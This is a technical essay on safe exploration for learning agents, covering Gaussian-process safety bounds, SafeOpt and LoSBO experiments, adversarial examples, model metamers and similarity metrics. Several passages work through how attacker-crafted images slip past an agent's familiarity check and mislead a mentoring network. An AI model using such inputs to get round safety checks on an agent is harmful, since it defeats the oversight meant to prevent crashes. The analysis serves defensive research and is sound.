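Safe exploration researchers have tested what happens when an algorithm relies on the wrong measure of similarity. Their agents, which usually have no mentor, start from a few inputs or states known to be safe, measure how safe each one is, and infer which others they can try next.

Most of this work models safety with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a function's value at a new point from measurements elsewhere and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The predictions depend on a kernel k(s, s'), which specifies how closely the values at two points should be related. A kernel also defines a distance. For every function f that fits the kernel,

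|f(s) − f(s')| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(k(s, s) + k(s', s') − 2k(s, s')).

The reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm ‖f‖ measures how rough f is relative to the kernel. The square root behaves as a distance, so this is a Lipschitz condition with ‖f‖ in place of L. For the common squared exponential kernel, the distance between nearby points is about |s − s'|/ℓ, where ℓ is the length scale. A length scale four times too long makes nearby points seem four times closer than they should.

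Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, applied the method to a simulated Mars rover. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, lets the rover enter a state only if the model predicts with high confidence that the state is safe, the rover can reach it from known safe states, and a safe route leads back. The last condition matters because the test area contained a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. A spot just inside the rim may be a metre from a safe one, but SafeMDP does not rely on the kernel to separate them. The researchers assume that the outcome of each move is known in advance, so the algorithm can search for a way back.

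On real elevation data for an area of 120 by 70 metres, the rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable ground without attempting an unsafe move. A version that did not check for a return route soon got stuck. But the researchers had to tune the kernel to get both safety and useful exploration on a one-metre grid, settling on a length scale of 14.5 metres. They also replaced the theorem's formula for the width of the safety margin with a fixed multiplier of 2. The run therefore does not test the theorem's guarantee.

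In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) measured the harm such shortcuts can do in SafeOpt, a related algorithm that searches for the best setting of, for example, a robot's controller without ever trying an unsafe one. SafeOpt's theorem needs an upper bound on the norm, but they report that all known implementations had used a fixed multiplier instead.

The experiment used 100 randomly generated functions of one variable, each with a norm of exactly 10. Each version of the algorithm ran 10,000 times on each function, with 20 evaluations per run. The guarantee allowed at most 1% of runs to include an unsafe evaluation.

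| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| Norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% |
| Norm bound 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.018% |

The guarantee has to hold for every function. With the norm bound of 2.5, the average failure rate was below 1%, but on the worst function the algorithm failed more than 13 times as often as the guarantee allows. Doubling the correct bound kept every run safe but stopped most of them from exploring, much like an agent that asks its mentor about everything.

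A kernel with a length scale four times too long had similar effects. Fiedler and colleagues report unsafe evaluations in 12.57% of all runs and in 9.43% of runs on the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, since the worst function cannot have a lower rate than the average, but both are far above 1%. A length scale five times too short made the search less effective. A different type of kernel with the correct length scale barely changed performance, so in these tests the scale of the distance mattered more than its exact form.

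LoSBO, the version that Fiedler and colleagues propose, does not use the kernel to decide what is safe. If a measurement at x gives the value y, the noise is at most E and the safety limit is h, the algorithm treats x' as safe only if

y − E − L · d(x, x') ≥ h.

The kernel still guides the search among the safe points, so a bad kernel worsens performance but not safety. The researchers argue that engineers can relate L to what they know about a machine, because L limits how fast performance changes with a setting, whereas nobody has a practical way to bound the norm.

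The zero in the table follows from the proof, however, because the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10%. They did not test LoSBO with an L that was too small. They also note that estimating L from data would require evaluations that already have to be safe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) considers estimating a Lipschitz constant about as difficult as estimating the norm. It proposes an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm from data, with its own safety theorem. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, notes that many researchers still fix the kernel's parameters in advance, and that it is not always clear how to choose them for a truly unknown function.

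## Whether adversarial examples refute local generalization or only the metric

The phrase "local generalization" is older than the safety assumption of the same name. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used it for the expected ability of a neural network to keep giving a high probability to the correct class for images close to a training image. This seemed reasonable because an imperceptibly small change to an image does not normally change what the image shows. But the researchers found that deep networks lack this property, and named the images that reveal the failure "adversarial examples".

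Szegedy and colleagues take an image x and a wrong label, and search for the smallest change r, in L_2 norm, that makes the network give that label to x + r. They found such changes for every network and every image they tried. For one small MNIST network, changes with an average norm of about 1.6 were enough to make all its answers wrong. That is half the distance between the 7 and the 9 that Goodfellow found close together. Random noise with a norm of about 2.8 caused the same network no errors. They therefore describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits.

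### The argument and its gap

This finding suggests an argument against the safety assumption:

1. A network's answer can change completely over a tiny distance.
2. The agent chooses its actions with a network.
3. So the risk of the agent's actions can jump over a tiny distance.
4. So local generalization fails for this agent.

The first three steps are sound if the two actions differ in risk and nothing stops the agent from following its network. If the network outputs "stop" for a picture of a stop sign and "continue" for a slightly altered copy, the probability of a crash may jump from 0 to 1. But the fourth step does not follow, because local generalization does not involve the network's action. It compares μ(s, π^m(s)) with μ(s, π^m(s')), the payoffs in state s of the actions the mentor chose in s and s'.

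Sensitivity examples even satisfy the inequality if the mentor's action depends only on the human label. By definition, that label is the same before and after the change, so the mentor says "stop" for both pictures, the left side is zero, and the inequality holds for every L and every distance. A mentor might react to something else in the picture, such as signs of tampering, but the network's error gives no reason to expect that. A counterexample needs two nearby states in which the mentor acts differently and the difference matters for safety.

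### Four roles for a network

The argument might still work if the guarantee involves a network in some other way. A network could propose the agent's actions, replace the human mentor, estimate risks, or compute the distance between states.

Suppose first that the network is the default policy, which proposes actions. A sensitivity example then produces a wrong proposal, and R, the bound on the expected number of wrong proposals, has to account for it. The familiarity check still limits the loss from each one to L · ε. What suffers is the assumption that wrong proposals are rare. In the journal paper, Plaut and colleagues bound R by a quantity of the order of

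(T/k) · (D · log k + 1/σ),

where k is the training budget and D measures how rich the class of policies is. The number σ limits how far anyone can concentrate the agent's states: no set of states may be more than 1/σ times as probable as it is under some fixed baseline distribution. Suppose, with an invented number, that all the misleading "pockets" together have a baseline probability of one in a billion. An attacker who presents nothing else forces σ down to 10^−9 or less, so the bound on R exceeds a billion. The paper has another version for attackers who can choose any state, but it requires such a simple class of policies that even an unknown threshold on a line is too complex. A network trained in the usual way generally comes with neither bound.

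Suppose the mentor is a network, as when a large model supervises a smaller agent, so that its outputs are the π^m in the inequality. Suppose also that the altered stop sign is 0.5 from the original in pixel distance, and that the mentor outputs "stop" for the original and "continue" for the copy, although continuing is fatal in both states. Reusing "continue" from the copy in the original state loses the full payoff of 1, so L must be at least 2. At a distance of 0.05, L must be at least 20. A sensitivity example therefore does refute local generalization for that mentor and that distance. A better distance would not correct the mentor's fatal advice about the altered sign, and the regret bound only compares the agent with the mentor. Human mentors can have the same weakness, since Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found small changes to photographs that reliably misled people.

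The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues doesn't use a network to estimate risks, and its agent never sees a payoff. But a designer might use such a network to estimate L. If the network estimates the chance of safely continuing at 0.02 for the original sign and 0.99 for the altered copy, the payoffs seem to jump by 0.97. The true payoff depends on the road and the car, and altering a few pixels in the camera image changes neither. The sensitivity example is therefore evidence against the estimates but not against the assumption. An invariance example can cause the opposite error. The estimates stay level while the true payoff falls, so the designer sets L too low.

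In the last role, the network supplies the distance. Sabour and colleagues altered photographs so that they were close to unrelated ones in a network's features. A stop sign altered in this way can lie next to a "continue" scene, which refutes local generalization for that embedding distance with any moderate L.

Salvatore and colleagues provide evidence that such alterations are easy to find. They used CLIP, a model that computes embeddings for both images and phrases, to search for images with a similarity of at least 0.6 to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom". Natural images typically score only about 0.3 with a fitting but vague phrase, and white noise scores about 0.25. The images above 0.6 vary in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and a meaningless string of letters gives much the same result. The search starts from random noise and stops once the similarity is high enough,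 so the images probably vary this much because almost any starting image has a high-scoring image nearby. This would endanger a familiarity check, although the experiment compared images with phrases and a familiarity check compares them with stored images.

### A stop sign under two distances

The following case uses invented numbers and a threshold ε of 1. The agent has asked about one stop sign, where the mentor said "stop", and about several open roads, where the mentor said "continue". Then it sees an altered stop sign. In pixel distance, the altered sign is 0.5 from the stored stop sign and 40 from the nearest "continue" state. In the network's embedding, it is 0.3 from a "continue" state.

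The network proposes "continue". Under pixel distance, the nearest state with that answer is 40 away, so the agent asks the mentor, who says "stop", and the car stops. Under the embedding distance, it is 0.3 away, so the agent follows the proposal and drives past the sign. If continuing is certain to cause a catastrophe, this pair requires an L of only 0.025 for pixel distance but at least 3.3 for the embedding. With ε at 1, the embedding's bound on the loss per mistake is then above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

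The pixel check also makes the agent ask when it doesn't need to. Suppose the agent sees an ordinary new photograph of a stop sign, with different light and a different street in the background. The network's proposed action, "stop", is correct, but the stored stop sign is 35 away in pixel distance, so the agent asks anyway. In the embedding, the two signs are 0.2 apart, so the agent stops without asking.

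The pixel check gives no protection against an invariance example. Suppose someone stretches a thin grey cable across a grey road that the mentor has approved. The cable changes 100 pixels by 0.05 in each of their three colour values, which is an L_2 distance of 0.87. A person who sees the cable would stop. A network that has never learned to detect cables outputs "continue", and the check allows it because the stored picture of the open road is within the threshold.

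| New picture | Proposal | Nearest state with that action, in pixels | Nearest state with that action, in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered stop sign | continue | 40: the agent asks | 0.3: the agent continues and crashes |
| Ordinary new stop sign | stop | 35: the agent asks needlessly | 0.2: the agent stops |
| Cable across a known road | continue | 0.87: the agent continues and crashes | 0.1: the agent continues and crashes |

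Raising the pixel threshold to 36 would make the agent miss many dangerous changes, although it would seem to handle both stop signs, since the altered one is still 40 from any "continue" state. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, replaced a whole animal in a photograph at a distance of 19. If the agent instead asked whenever *either* distance exceeded 1, it would catch the altered sign, but it would still ask about every ordinary one and still hit the cable.

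### The case for blaming the metric

The altered stop sign is close to one group of states in pixel distance and to another in embedding distance. A defender of local generalization can say that every adversarial example involves this kind of disagreement between two metrics. Such a disagreement cannot refute the claim that advice carries over between nearby states under some third metric.

The strongest support for this position comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines a feature as any number computed from an image, and calls a feature *useful* if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is *robustly* useful if the correlation survives every small change an attacker is allowed to make, and "non-robust" otherwise. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label,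 whether or not people can see it.

To test whether non-robust features really carry information, the researchers took training images and changed each one slightly so that a standard network assigned it to some other class. They then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the resulting data set looks wrongly labelled throughout. They trained new networks on it and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels:

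| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet. In the last row, every feature that people can see points to a wrong class, so the networks must have learned from something else, evidently real clues to the new class that the small changes had added. The altered stop sign may likewise have moved a long way in directions that predict labels but people do not notice.

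Ilyas and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified task with two classes, each following a normal distribution with the same covariance Σ. The best classifier for this task uses Mahalanobis distance, as some novelty detectors do. The attacker pays a penalty C for the Euclidean size of a change. With n coordinates, the attack increases the classifier's loss by

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − n,

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and I is the identity matrix. For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when the variance is equal in every direction, so that the two distances agree up to scale. For instance, take two coordinates and C = 4. Variances of 1 and 1 give an increase of 1.56, while variances of 1.5 and 0.5 give 3.44. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability arises exactly from the misfit between the two metrics. Their formula supports a slightly weaker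 claim, since 1.56 is still above zero when the metrics fit perfectly.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also shows that training against attacks moves the learned metric towards the attacker's. It describes adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, because the features they exploit are non-robust only "under a human-selected notion of similarity".

This explains why an embedding can work well in ordinary use and fail under attack. Non-robust features predict labels on natural images, so a distance built from them may correctly transfer the mentor's advice from one natural scene to another. The distance becomes unreliable when someone changes those features without changing the scene.

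Not every adversarial example fits this account. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran (2019) constructed some that do not exploit non-robust features and teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful at all.

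The cause of adversarial examples makes no difference to the inequality, because neither a bug nor a non-robust feature changes the mentor's answer or the payoff. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. Separately trained networks tend to learn the same non-robust features, which is why, according to Ilyas and colleagues, one alteration often fools many of them. If so, a second network used only for the familiarity check would protect less against adversarial examples caused by these features than against those caused by bugs in the first network's weights.

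### Whether the assumption could ever be false

In the X-ray example, Plaut and colleagues deal with the abrupt rise in risk at 3 mm by changing the encoding. A critic could object that if every counterexample leads to a new metric, no observation could count against local generalization. The objection would also apply to the more standard assumption of Lipschitz continuity, because the choice of encoding raises similar questions there, as Plaut and colleagues point out.

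The critic is right about the bare claim that some suitable distance exists, which excludes nothing because the trivial distances make it true for every mentor and environment. But once a designer has specified a distance and a value of L, a single pair of states can refute the assumption. Payoffs are not directly observable, so testing a pair may take many trials in a simulator, but any claim about probabilities has this practical difficulty.

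Revising the metric also means the agent may have to ask more questions. Suppose the designer has divided the possible states into N groups and treats all states within a group as similar. Each counterexample reveals a group in which an action is safe in some states and dangerous in others, and the designer splits that group in two. After m counterexamples there are N + m groups, and the familiarity check may need up to |A| · (N + m) questions for correct proposals, where |A| is the number of actions. With 1,000 groups, two actions and one counterexample per 100 steps, a million-step run could need 22,000 such questions, against 2,000 without the revisions. If counterexamples kept arriving at that rate, the number of questions would grow linearly with the length of the run, and the agent would never become self-sufficient. The assumption therefore does predict that counterexamples to a well-chosen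 distance become rare.

The program must also compute each revised distance before it asks the mentor. To put altered stop signs far from open roads, it has to recognize an altered stop sign from the picture alone, which is the task the network failed at. Adding the one known altered picture to a list of exceptions would be easy to compute, but an attacker can produce another picture that is not on the list.

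Revising the metric after a catastrophe in real use is too late. The designer has to find the counterexamples beforehand, in a simulator or by showing pairs of inputs to the mentor. A substantive claim would therefore be that, for a particular task, people can find *in advance* a distance that a program can compute, with a moderate L and few groups to cover. This may well be false for photographs that an attacker can choose freely. Pixel distance and ordinary embeddings both fail to meet these conditions.

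### A good distance with too little data

Another explanation for adversarial examples is a failure of learning. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) construct tasks for which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no algorithm can learn a robust one from the data it gets.

For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 23 coordinates. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, which allows about 4.2 million combinations. A randomly chosen rule assigns each combination one of two labels. The last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign always matches the label.

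- A classifier that knows the rule can look up the signs of the first 22 coordinates. No change smaller than 1 can flip any of these signs, so the classifier is perfectly accurate and robust.
- A classifier that uses only the sign of the last coordinate is also perfectly accurate, and it is easy to learn.
- An attacker can set the last coordinate to zero with a tiny change. A learner then has to rely on the rule, but 50,000 examples reveal the labels of at most 1.2% of the combinations. For the rest it can only guess, so its robust accuracy is below 51% on average.

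Euclidean distance is adequate for this task. States with different labels differ in at least one of the first 22 coordinates and are therefore at least 2 apart. If a wrong label means certain catastrophe, local generalization holds with L = 0.5. An agent with ε = 1 would never reuse a label where it was wrong, even after the attacker had changed the last coordinate. But it would have to ask about every new combination of the first 22 coordinates it met, and the 4.2 million possible combinations make the covering number too large.

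On this task, finding a metric with a small covering number is the same problem as learning a robust classifier. A defender of the "only the metric" position could propose a distance that puts all combinations with the same label together. Such a distance exists, but computing it requires the rule that nobody can learn from the data.

Prach and Lampert also prove that exponentially many examples are enough for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example, similar to how the familiarity check reuses advice. If inputs have D coordinates between 0 and 1, and some classifier withstands every L_∞ change of size δ, then a nearest-neighbour classifier with about 37 · (1/δ)^D examples can reach 99% robust accuracy for changes of half that size. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates, the formula gives about 37 × 10^3,072 examples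 at δ = 0.1.

Prach and Lampert found traces of the same pattern in CIFAR-10, though real images are surely easier to learn than a random rule. The 1,024 directions in which the images vary least account for only 0.02% of the total variance, far too little for a robust classifier to use, yet an ordinary network trained on them alone reached about 39% accuracy. The 16 directions in which the images vary most account for about 72% of the variance, but training on them alone gave only about 43% accuracy. When they removed the directions in between, ordinary accuracy was still 86%, but robust accuracy was only 35%.

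Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised the share of test images with provably robust answers by about five percentage points. More computation without more data helped much less. The networks were also flexible enough to fit the training images robustly, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' results. Prach and Lampert cite Schmidt and colleagues (2018), who studied a simpler task where one example is enough to train an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates.

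These results weaken the claim that adversarial examples are only a matter of the metric. They do not revive the original argument against local generalization, because a shortage of training data does not affect payoffs or the mentor's policy.

### How robust current models are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with a standard set of attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its 186 robust models with ordinary networks. For L_∞ changes, the most robust model in each category scored as follows:

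| Data set | Largest change | Robust model, unaltered images | Robust model, attacked images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

The newest of these robust models dates from 2024, so better ones may exist. But the scores under attack are upper limits, since stronger attacks might succeed where the standard ones failed. Bartoldson and colleagues found that changes of 8/255 also make some CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable to people, so not every failure reflects a flaw in the network.

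Models that combine images with language have the same weakness. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about pictures. Without a defence, its performance under attack fell to nearly zero. Training the whole model on attacked images made it worse on both attacked and ordinary ones. This training helped only after the researchers replaced the part that processes images with one that was already robust. With such a replacement, question-answering accuracy under strong attacks was 11.7% higher on average than with earlier defences that kept the original embedding space.

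Malik and colleagues also found that strong random transformations of each image made an undefended model perform about as well as the robust ones. The attacker in that test knew the model's weights but not about the transformations, and one who expected them might do better.

For an agent with a familiarity check, these failures increase the number of wrong proposals. If the agent used one of the CIFAR-10 networks in the table for a million steps, with fixed weights, the ordinary network would make about 5,000 mistakes on unaltered images and the robust one about 64,000. If an attacker altered every image, the robust network would make about 247,000 mistakes, and the ordinary one might be wrong every time, as a standard network was in Salvatore and colleagues' tests. On these figures, the robust network makes fewer mistakes only if attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. With the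 robust network under constant attack, L · ε would have to be about 4 × 10^−7 to keep the bound on total regret at 0.1. With a moderate L, the agent would then recognize little except exact copies of what it had already seen.

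## Whether a usable distance can match what a network treats as similar

Two kinds of similarity affect an agent with a familiarity check. The designer's distance determines which states a stored answer covers, while the network that proposes actions treats inputs as similar when it responds to them in much the same way. If the two matched, the designer could infer from one correct answer in a region how the network behaves throughout it.

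Comparing the network's final answers is too crude, because a network can output "continue" for a motorway and for a car park for different reasons. Researchers have instead looked at a network's internal activity, gradients and response to further training. Ideally, the distance used in a proof would obey the triangle inequality, stay fixed while the network trains, and allow a small number of balls to cover the possible states. The proof would also need a known constant K, the most that the network's output can change per unit of distance. K is different from L, which describes the mentor and the world.

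### Inputs with the same internal activity

A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activations at some stage of a network as a natural image or sound. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from white noise and adjusted it step by step until its activations matched those of the natural input. They accepted a metamer only if the match was far closer than the match between random pairs of natural inputs and the network put the metamer and the natural input in the same class.

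People then sorted metamers from ten image networks into 16 categories. They recognized fewer metamers at each successive network stage, and did little better than chance on those from the last stages. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise. Results were similar for two speech networks, where people tried to identify a word from a list of 793, and for networks trained without labels.

If φ(s) is the list of activations at one stage, the natural distance is the pseudometric ‖φ(s) − φ(s')‖, under which a metamer is almost zero distance from its original. Suppose the original shows an open road, where the mentor says "continue", and the metamer looks like the output of a broken camera, where the mentor says "stop". If driving on blindly is certain to be catastrophic and the two are 0.01 apart, L must be at least 100. Sabour and colleagues had shown that one photograph can have nearly the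 same network features as another. Metamers show that an input with no recognizable content can also closely match a photograph's features.

Using an earlier stage helps because it merges fewer inputs. In a feedforward network, each stage computes only from the one before, so two inputs with identical activations at one stage have identical activations at all later ones. But an earlier stage also separates more harmless variations, so the agent has more to ask about.

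The inputs a search finds depend on its method, so metamers do not prove that every input a network treats as similar to an image looks like noise. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search to find inputs with similar activations. For late layers of standard networks, it found images that were further from the original than metamers were, but that other networks recognized far more often. A camera is unlikely to record a metamer by accident, so the danger comes mainly from someone who designs the input.

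Part of the mismatch is specific to each network. Feather and colleagues could predict how well people would recognize a network's metamers from how well other networks recognized them. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes metamers made by switching the optimization between several networks every few steps, and some of these looked natural and recognizable even for late layers. A designer could similarly take the largest of several networks' distances, which is still a pseudometric. A false match would then occur only if every network made it. But if two networks each sort the states into 1,000 groups, combining them could produce up to a million groups, so the number of questions would stay low only if the networks largely agreed.

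Changes to training also made metamers more recognizable, though Feather and colleagues found that late-stage metamers were still much less recognizable than natural inputs in every model. According to the summary of their results in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), training on adversarial examples helped most. But recognizability did not simply follow resistance to attack, so a good robustness score does not guarantee that a network and people treat the same inputs as equivalent.

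### Inputs whose gradients align

In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) set out to explain why networks they had trained on badly aligned building maps could still learn to align the maps with satellite images. Over three rounds of training and realignment, the median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5. They proposed that a network averages out the errors in the labels of inputs it treats as similar, so they needed to define "similar".

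Let f(x) be the network's output and ∇f(x) its gradient with respect to the network's parameters. To raise the output at x by a small amount h, training can change the parameters by h∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖². The output at another input x' then changes by about

h · (∇f(x) · ∇f(x')) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

If no adjustment can move one output without moving the other, the network cannot distinguish the two inputs. Scaling both gradients to length 1 gives a symmetric measure between −1 and 1:

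k(x, x') = (∇f(x) · ∇f(x')) / (‖∇f(x)‖ · ‖∇f(x')‖).

Charpiat and colleagues prove that if k(x, x') = 1, then f(x) = f(x'). For example, if the last layer is linear with a bias, the output is w · a(x) + b, where a(x) is the list of activations entering that layer. The gradient with respect to w is a(x), and the gradient with respect to b is always 1. When k = 1, the full gradients at x and x' point in the same direction, and because both have the same entry of 1, they must also have the same length. Therefore a(x) = a(x'), and the outputs are equal.

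The difference 1 − k is not a metric. For three gradients at angles of 0°, 30° and 60°, it is 0.13 for each neighbouring pair but 0.5 for the outer pair. Taking √(2(1 − k)) solves this, because it is the Euclidean distance between the scaled gradients. With this distance, the researchers obtain

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ C · √(2(1 − k(x, x'))),

where C depends on the network. They state that C exists under mild conditions but do not give its value. At k = 0.99 the output can differ by up to 0.14 · C, which tells a designer nothing until someone calculates C.

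In the satellite task, the nearest neighbours of a suburban scene usually showed the same sort of houses and vegetation, but some showed large buildings, and the researchers could not see why the network treated them as similar. The neighbourhoods also changed between the three rounds of training. In the second round, each of the 20 scenes they examined was closer to all the others than in the rounds before and after.

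A toy experiment is more encouraging about the covering number. When a network learned to predict a sine wave, the number of neighbours per input was inversely proportional to the wave's frequency, so doubling the frequency would halve the neighbours and roughly double the number of balls needed to cover the inputs. The covering number therefore seems to reflect how many distinctions the task requires, even though a gradient has one coordinate per network parameter.

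Training can also bring this similarity closer to human judgement by rewarding a high k for pairs that people consider alike. Charpiat and colleagues found that doing so sped up early training on MNIST but made little or no difference on CIFAR-10, where the images in each class vary more.

### Predictions that move together

He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, measured the effect of training directly. They took one training step on an input x and calculated

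S(x, x') = |change in the prediction at x'| / |change in the prediction at x|.

They call a network locally elastic if this ratio is high for similar inputs and falls gradually as x' moves away from x. On two artificial data sets, they compared the ratio with the distance between points, measured along the shape of the data. The correlations were −0.97 and −0.92 for ordinary networks, against −0.48 and −0.14 for linear networks of the same size.

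The evidence from real images is mixed. He and Su gave two classes the same label, trained networks to distinguish them from other classes, then tried to separate the two using only the recorded ratios. With a two-layer network, the ratios separated 5s from 9s with 89.3% accuracy, compared with 56.3% for clustering the raw pixels. For 3s and 5s, however, the ratios gave 50.3%, no better than guessing, while pixels gave 69.0%. A gradient-based version of the measure, used with a convolutional network, was more reliable on digits, with accuracy between 64.1% and 97.6%. On six pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, no version exceeded 63.0%.

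S is not symmetric, so it is not a distance. If the gradients at x and x' point the same way but the one at x' is three times as long, a small step gives S(x, x') = 3 and S(x', x) = 1/3. He and Su relate a version of their measure to the distance between gradients, but they acknowledge that local elasticity still lacks a mathematical foundation. *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2021), a follow-up, notes that for almost all finite networks of practical interest, no one has even proved that training converges.

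For the agent, local elasticity has more to do with R, the number of wrong proposals, than with L, because it measures how far the effect of a mentor's answer spreads, not whether that answer is right elsewhere. One answer about a stop sign may correct the network's proposals for many other stop signs, which lowers R. But if the same training step also changes the network's proposals for speed-limit signs, the change may create new mistakes.

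### What the proofs can use

| Meaning of "similar" | Triangle inequality | Fixed during training | Covering number | Constant K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same activations | yes | no | finite if the activations are bounded | computable bound, often very large |
| Aligned gradients | for √(2(1 − k)), but not for 1 − k | no | finite, but possibly enormous | exists, value unknown |
| Predictions move together | no | no | undefined without a distance | none known |

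For activations just before a linear last layer, K is the length of the weight vector, so it is easy to find. For activations at earlier layers, multiplying together the most that each later layer can stretch distances gives an upper bound on K. The triangle inequality is the least important of the four properties here, because the basic regret and query bounds need only a yes-or-no similarity relation.

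It matters more whether gradient distances stay stable during training. In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) tracked the tangent kernel, the table of inner products between the gradients at all training inputs, through one training run. The kernel's change from its initial value peaked at 4.8 times the size of the initial kernel and was still 2.4 times that size at the end. Gradient distances from the start of such a run would be a poor guide to what the finished network treats as similar.

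If the distance changes over time, the safety bound can still hold, but the agent may have to ask more questions. The safety bound depends only on the distance at the moment of decision, so the loss from a mistake is still at most L · ε if local generalization holds with that L for the current version. The query bound counts states that were more than ε apart when the agent stored them, and a new version can make previously familiar states unfamiliar. If the designer uses B versions in turn, and each allows at most N mutually unfamiliar states per action, the check can force up to B · |A| · N questions for correct proposals. With two actions and N = 1,000, the limit is 2,000 questions for one version and 40,000 for 20.

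If the distance changes at every step, the bound becomes useless. The designer can measure distances with a frozen copy of the network, but those distances describe the copy and not the network that keeps learning.

### Building the properties into a network

Designers can restrict a network during training instead of extracting a distance from it afterward. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP, which rescales the hidden layers' weights after every training step to limit how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. SNGP also replaces the usual output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, so that uncertainty can grow with distance from the training data.

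*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer treatment of SNGP, argues that this distance matters as much as the distance to the boundary between classes, which an ordinary classifier's confidence mainly reflects.

Limiting the stretch can also prevent a network from merging different inputs. If a layer adds a correction g(x) to its input x, and g changes by at most α < 1 per unit of distance, then by the triangle inequality the layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. Ten such layers with α = 0.1 multiply distances by a factor between about 0.35 and 2.6. Two different inputs therefore can't have identical features, so the network has no exact metamers.

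But features that preserve pixel distance also preserve its faults. In the earlier driving example, an ordinary new stop sign was 35 away from the stored one in pixel distance, while a cable across a known road was only 0.87 away from the picture of the empty road. After the ten layers, the two stop signs are still at least 12 apart and the cable is at most 2.3 from the empty road, so no threshold can accept the new stop sign and reject the cable. To reverse their order, the largest possible stretch must be more than 40 times the smallest, and here the ratio is about seven. With α = 0.5 the ratio is about 59,000, so the features could put the pictures in the right order, but the bounds don't guarantee it.

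*LipSim* (2023) guarantees only the upper limit. It shows that DreamSim, the perceptual distance that closely matched people's judgements, is vulnerable to adversarial examples. It then builds a distance by extracting features with a network that never increases Euclidean distances, projecting them onto the unit ball, and taking the cosine distance between the results. The paper presents this as the first perceptual distance with provable guarantees and reports that it also agrees well with human similarity judgements.

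Such a certificate follows from a short calculation. Let u and v be the projected features of two images, both of length 1, so that their cosine distance is 1 − u · v. Neither the extractor nor the projection can make a change to an image larger, so changing the first image by δ moves u by at most ‖δ‖. Since v has length 1, u · v also changes by at most ‖δ‖, and so does the distance. For example, if a stop sign is 1.0 away from a "continue" scene, an alteration of size 0.5 cannot bring it closer than 0.5.

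This bound covers only small alterations. Changing every value of a photograph with 150,528 values by 8/255 produces a change with an L_2 norm of 12.2. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so the bound guarantees nothing against a change of that size.

The certificate also covers only whether the distance is stable, not whether it agrees with people. If a network gives every image the same features, its distance is perfectly stable because it is always zero. If a distance is never larger than pixel distance, every pair of states that violates local generalization for some L in pixel distance also violates it for the same L in the new distance. The certified distance can prevent an attacker from creating false matches between images that started far apart, but a 3 and a 5 that have almost the same pixels must remain close under it.

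### A distance aligned with human labels

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the human labels if, for every input x, any x₁ with the same label and any x₂ with a different one,

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

L_p norms failed to meet this ideal, and Lemma 4 shows that building a distance that meets it is as hard as the classification task. In one direction, the proof uses a classifier that stores one correctly labelled example of each class and gives every new input x the label of the nearest example. Only the stored example of the right class has the same label as x, so by the definition it is the nearest. With an aligned distance, ten labelled images would therefore be enough to classify every possible handwritten digit without error.

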